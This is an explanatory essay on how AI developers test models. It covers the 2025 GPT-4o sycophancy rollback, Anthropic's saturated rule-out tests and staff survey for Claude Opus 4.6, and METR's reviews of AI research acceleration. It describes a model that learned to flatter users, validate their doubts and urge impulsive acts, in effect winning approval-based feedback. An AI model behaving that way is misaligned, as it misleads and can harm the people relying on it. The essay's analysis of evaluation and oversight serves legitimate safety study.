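OpenAI finished rolling out the update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model gets before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The fault was sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a sycophantic model may exploit quirks in the people who judge it, so that its answers look better without being better. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated GPT-4o flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

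That was OpenAI's second account. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and gave few details. Willison (2025) called the first "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good engineering report after an outage.

The problem arose during reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI used several reward signals at once. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the sycophancy worse.

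Testing changes one at a time can easily miss this. Suppose the main signal starts at 60% of the total reward and keeps flattery down as long as it stays at or above 50%. Three changes that each take away five percentage points will all pass when tested separately, because each leaves the main signal at 55%, but together they lower it to 45%.

### Good scores and an uneasy feeling

Before releasing the combined update, OpenAI ran it on fixed sets of test prompts, called offline evaluations, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who spend time talking to each new model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

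No release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's written guide to how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users.

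OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it had responded well, and a week later it called this "the wrong call".

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model partly on the same kind of feedback. A model trained to win approval should do well on a test of approval, much as the translation system Shy-hunyuan-MT did well on metrics that resembled its training rewards. As on Chatbot Arena, more votes would not have solved this problem.

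An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose users prefer the new model in 52% of ordinary conversations but in only 20% of those seeking personal advice, which make up 1% of the total. The new model still wins 51.7% of all comparisons. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a fault that affects one user in a hundred reaches 5 million people. They may not object straight away, because someone who hears that a shaky business plan is brilliant may well press thumbs-up and discover the plan's flaws months later.

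The testers' judgement doesn't seem to have narrowed, because they noticed something that the scores didn't show. The decision to release looks a little more like surrogation, which means treating a measure as the goal, though OpenAI says it regards its offline evaluations as a proxy for usefulness.

Hindsight makes the testers' warning look stronger than it was. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, and it doesn't say in its account how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If one update in ten is bad, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the bad ones and 30% of the good ones, their unease is a false alarm about three times in four. That wouldn't be enough reason to cancel an update, but it would be worth spending another week to find out what bothers them.

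OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. The new tests should help with sycophancy, but OpenAI acknowledges that its evaluations won't catch everything. The next fault may again be one that nobody has a test for, and somebody will then have to decide how much unease is enough to stop a release.

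### Tests that clear a model when it fails

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards once a model has certain dangerous abilities. To show that a model lacks one of these abilities, the company has used rule-out tests, made up of tasks that any model with the ability should be able to do. A model that fails them can't have the ability. A model that passes may still lack it, because the tasks are easier than what the ability itself involves.

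How much a pass means depends on how often harmless models pass. If d is the chance, before testing, that a model has the ability, and q is the chance that a model without it would pass, then after a pass the chance is

d / (d + (1 − d)q).

With d at 10% and q at 5%, a pass raises the chance to 69%, which is a serious warning. Once q reaches 90%, a pass raises it only to 11%, so the test offers no reassurance and little cause for alarm.

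Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, describes this happening in several areas:

| Ability | Tests that no longer cleared the model | What Anthropic turned to |
|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Most of the automated tests | A staff survey and impressions from use |
| Cyberattacks | All current tests, with about 100% on Cybench and 66% on CyberGym | Plans for harder tests and more monitoring for misuse |
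| Biological weapons | All six short computational tasks, and BioMysteryBench | Trials with biologists who used the model, and probing by outside experts |

Anthropic calls the cyber tests saturated even though a score of 66% on CyberGym is far from the maximum. Anthropic uses the word more loosely than its statistical definition, to mean that the tests can no longer track progress or give useful signals about future models.

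The AI R&D-4 threshold caused the most trouble. A model crosses it if it could fully replace an entry-level researcher working remotely for Anthropic. In one of the rule-out tests, a model has to speed up machine-learning code, and Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speedup would take a human expert 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with experimental tooling, more than twice its result with the standard setup. The later Claude Mythos Preview reached 399-fold, according to the web notes *Claude Opus 4.6*, apparently without the experimental tooling.

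Opus 4.6 still failed an easier test. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, it solved an average of 21.2, just short of the 22.5 that Anthropic had set as a checkpoint for more modest autonomy. Anthropic had already put the safeguards for that level in place. Failing this test isn't very reassuring, because OpenAI's audit found that many hard tasks in Verified reject correct solutions. Such faults make a model look less capable than it is, so a test meant to rule out a capability can miss a model that should have raised concern.

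Anthropic also changed the threshold for a biology trial in which experts used the model to plan a difficult laboratory procedure and graders counted critical failures out of 18. It had earlier treated an average below 4.5 as an important warning sign, but after consulting experts it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which it considered closer to what real laboratory work demands. The group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, so the model would have passed under either threshold. But the trials are hard to compare over time because the groups had different numbers of days to work. The Opus 4 group averaged 8.4 failures with two days, the Opus 4.6 group 6.6 with three, and the Opus 4.5 group 5.6 with four, so the extra time alone might explain the improvement.

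### Sixteen answers

With most of the automated tests out of use, Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6, with three months of better tooling, would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher in their area. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Several of them had given other answers that didn't fit with this, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. The company reported that all five either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as none out of 16.

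That wasn't quite accurate. METR (2026) saw the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations, and found in its original review that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. One of the five had never directly answered the question as Anthropic meant it, so the correct result was none out of 15.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), in a version that anticipates Anthropic's corrections, raises more serious objections. The survey's lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so sixteen people who each saw a 40% chance would all have answered "unlikely". Staff also read at the start of the survey that it was a main input to the safety decision, and the crucial question appeared under a heading about abilities "we don't expect to see".

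The follow-ups could also bias the result, because Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers suggested higher risk. If any of the other 11 had misread the question in a way that made the risk look lower, nobody would have found out. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had seen only summaries.

### What the staff knew

In the survey, staff reported weaknesses that the automated tests had not shown. Opus 4.6 struggled to manage a week of ordinary, ambiguous work, to weigh the organisation's priorities and to revise a plan when it learned something new. It also missed consequences of its changes that no test covered. The staff used the model for real work, which represents its actual uses much better than a set of timed coding problems does. Anthropic argues that measuring effects on its own research may be cheaper and more accurate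 than building another fixed set of tasks.

The number of respondents is an obvious weakness. Five of 16 first gave an answer other than "unlikely", and if the 16 were a random sample, the share of all technical staff who would have done so could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 59%. But a larger survey wouldn't help much if colleagues share the same assumptions. When the errors in n people's judgements have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

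n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judgements. With a correlation of 0.3, 16 people are worth 2.9 independent judges, and 160 people only 3.3. Colleagues who use the same tools and read the same internal reports may well agree this much.

Choosing respondents also involves a trade-off. Earlier surveys concentrated on Anthropic's heaviest users, whose work may be unusually easy to automate, so this one deliberately included others. But as Anthropic acknowledges, people who have used a model less have less informed opinions about it.

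Staff may also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a separate survey, METR (2026) found that people estimated, on average, that AI made their work about twice as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate such gains. Overestimation would make a model look more capable than it is, so it wouldn't lead Anthropic to clear a dangerous one. An interest in the outcome could lead to that mistake, because the Anthropic respondents worked for the company that wanted to release the model and knew what their answers were for.

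The tests weren't fully independent of the model either. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively, under time pressure, to debug the software that evaluated it. The company found no sign that the model had dangerous goals, but warned that teams in a hurry may accept changes they don't fully understand.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic could release the model under its existing safeguards, but wrote that the system for deciding this had "broken down". Mowshowitz added that every other company's system was worse.

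METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but considered Anthropic's published evidence inadequate to show it. METR relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a risky field of science. That use came after the release, so it couldn't have informed the decision in February.

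In practice, the survey mattered less than these criticisms suggest. If Opus 4.6 had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, Anthropic would have had to meet a security standard and explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. It already applied that standard to Opus 4.6, and it had promised to write such a report for every model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that its compliance wouldn't depend on a subjective judgement. It prepared one for Opus 4.6 even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold.

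### Measuring the pace of research

METR had also objected that a model might greatly speed up AI research without being able to replace a researcher. For example, it could run all the experiments while people still chose the direction. By August the discussion had moved to this question. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) updated the threshold for automated AI research, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) noted that the company was seeing signs of acceleration.

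Staff judgement remained important, and its public summary was more confident than the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public version described a marked speedup from AI that fell short of doubling the pace of its research. In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a true figure above two was still plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

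In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

For this review, METR had much better evidence than 16 survey answers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. The staff concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them.

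Part of the evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic had introduced it with Claude Mythos Preview, using the method of Ho and colleagues, according to the web notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Such an index can outlast any single test, because evaluators can keep adding harder ones. It also lets them measure a rate of progress instead of answering a yes-or-no question. On this index, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, or because its earlier scores were too low.

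Even a perfect index of this kind would leave out much of what the staff had noticed in February. Their doubts were about ambiguous work, changing plans and judging what matters, but the index measures progress on tasks specified well enough to score.

METR's assessment is more independent than a staff survey, and METR took no payment for it, but outsiders can't check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so readers must rely largely on the judgement of a few METR researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that METR's team hadn't expected such a large acceleration, and quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as believing that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for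 "dramatic acceleration".

Better access hasn't solved the measurement problem. Later in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Anthropic has started to publish other kinds of evidence. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

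In December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure that doesn't depend on test questions or opinions, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). OpenAI had already released a similar record. Pretraining loss shows how well a model predicts ordinary text before any later training. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that came next. A model that gives each piece a probability of one tenth has a loss of 2.3. Raising that probability to one fifth lowers the loss to 1.6.

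OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss has an advantage over a rule-out test here because it has no pass mark and can keep falling as models improve. But Kaplan warns that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn much of how to write code, solve scientific problems and behave towards users. GPT-4o's flattery also came from that stage, so a limit on loss would not have caught it.
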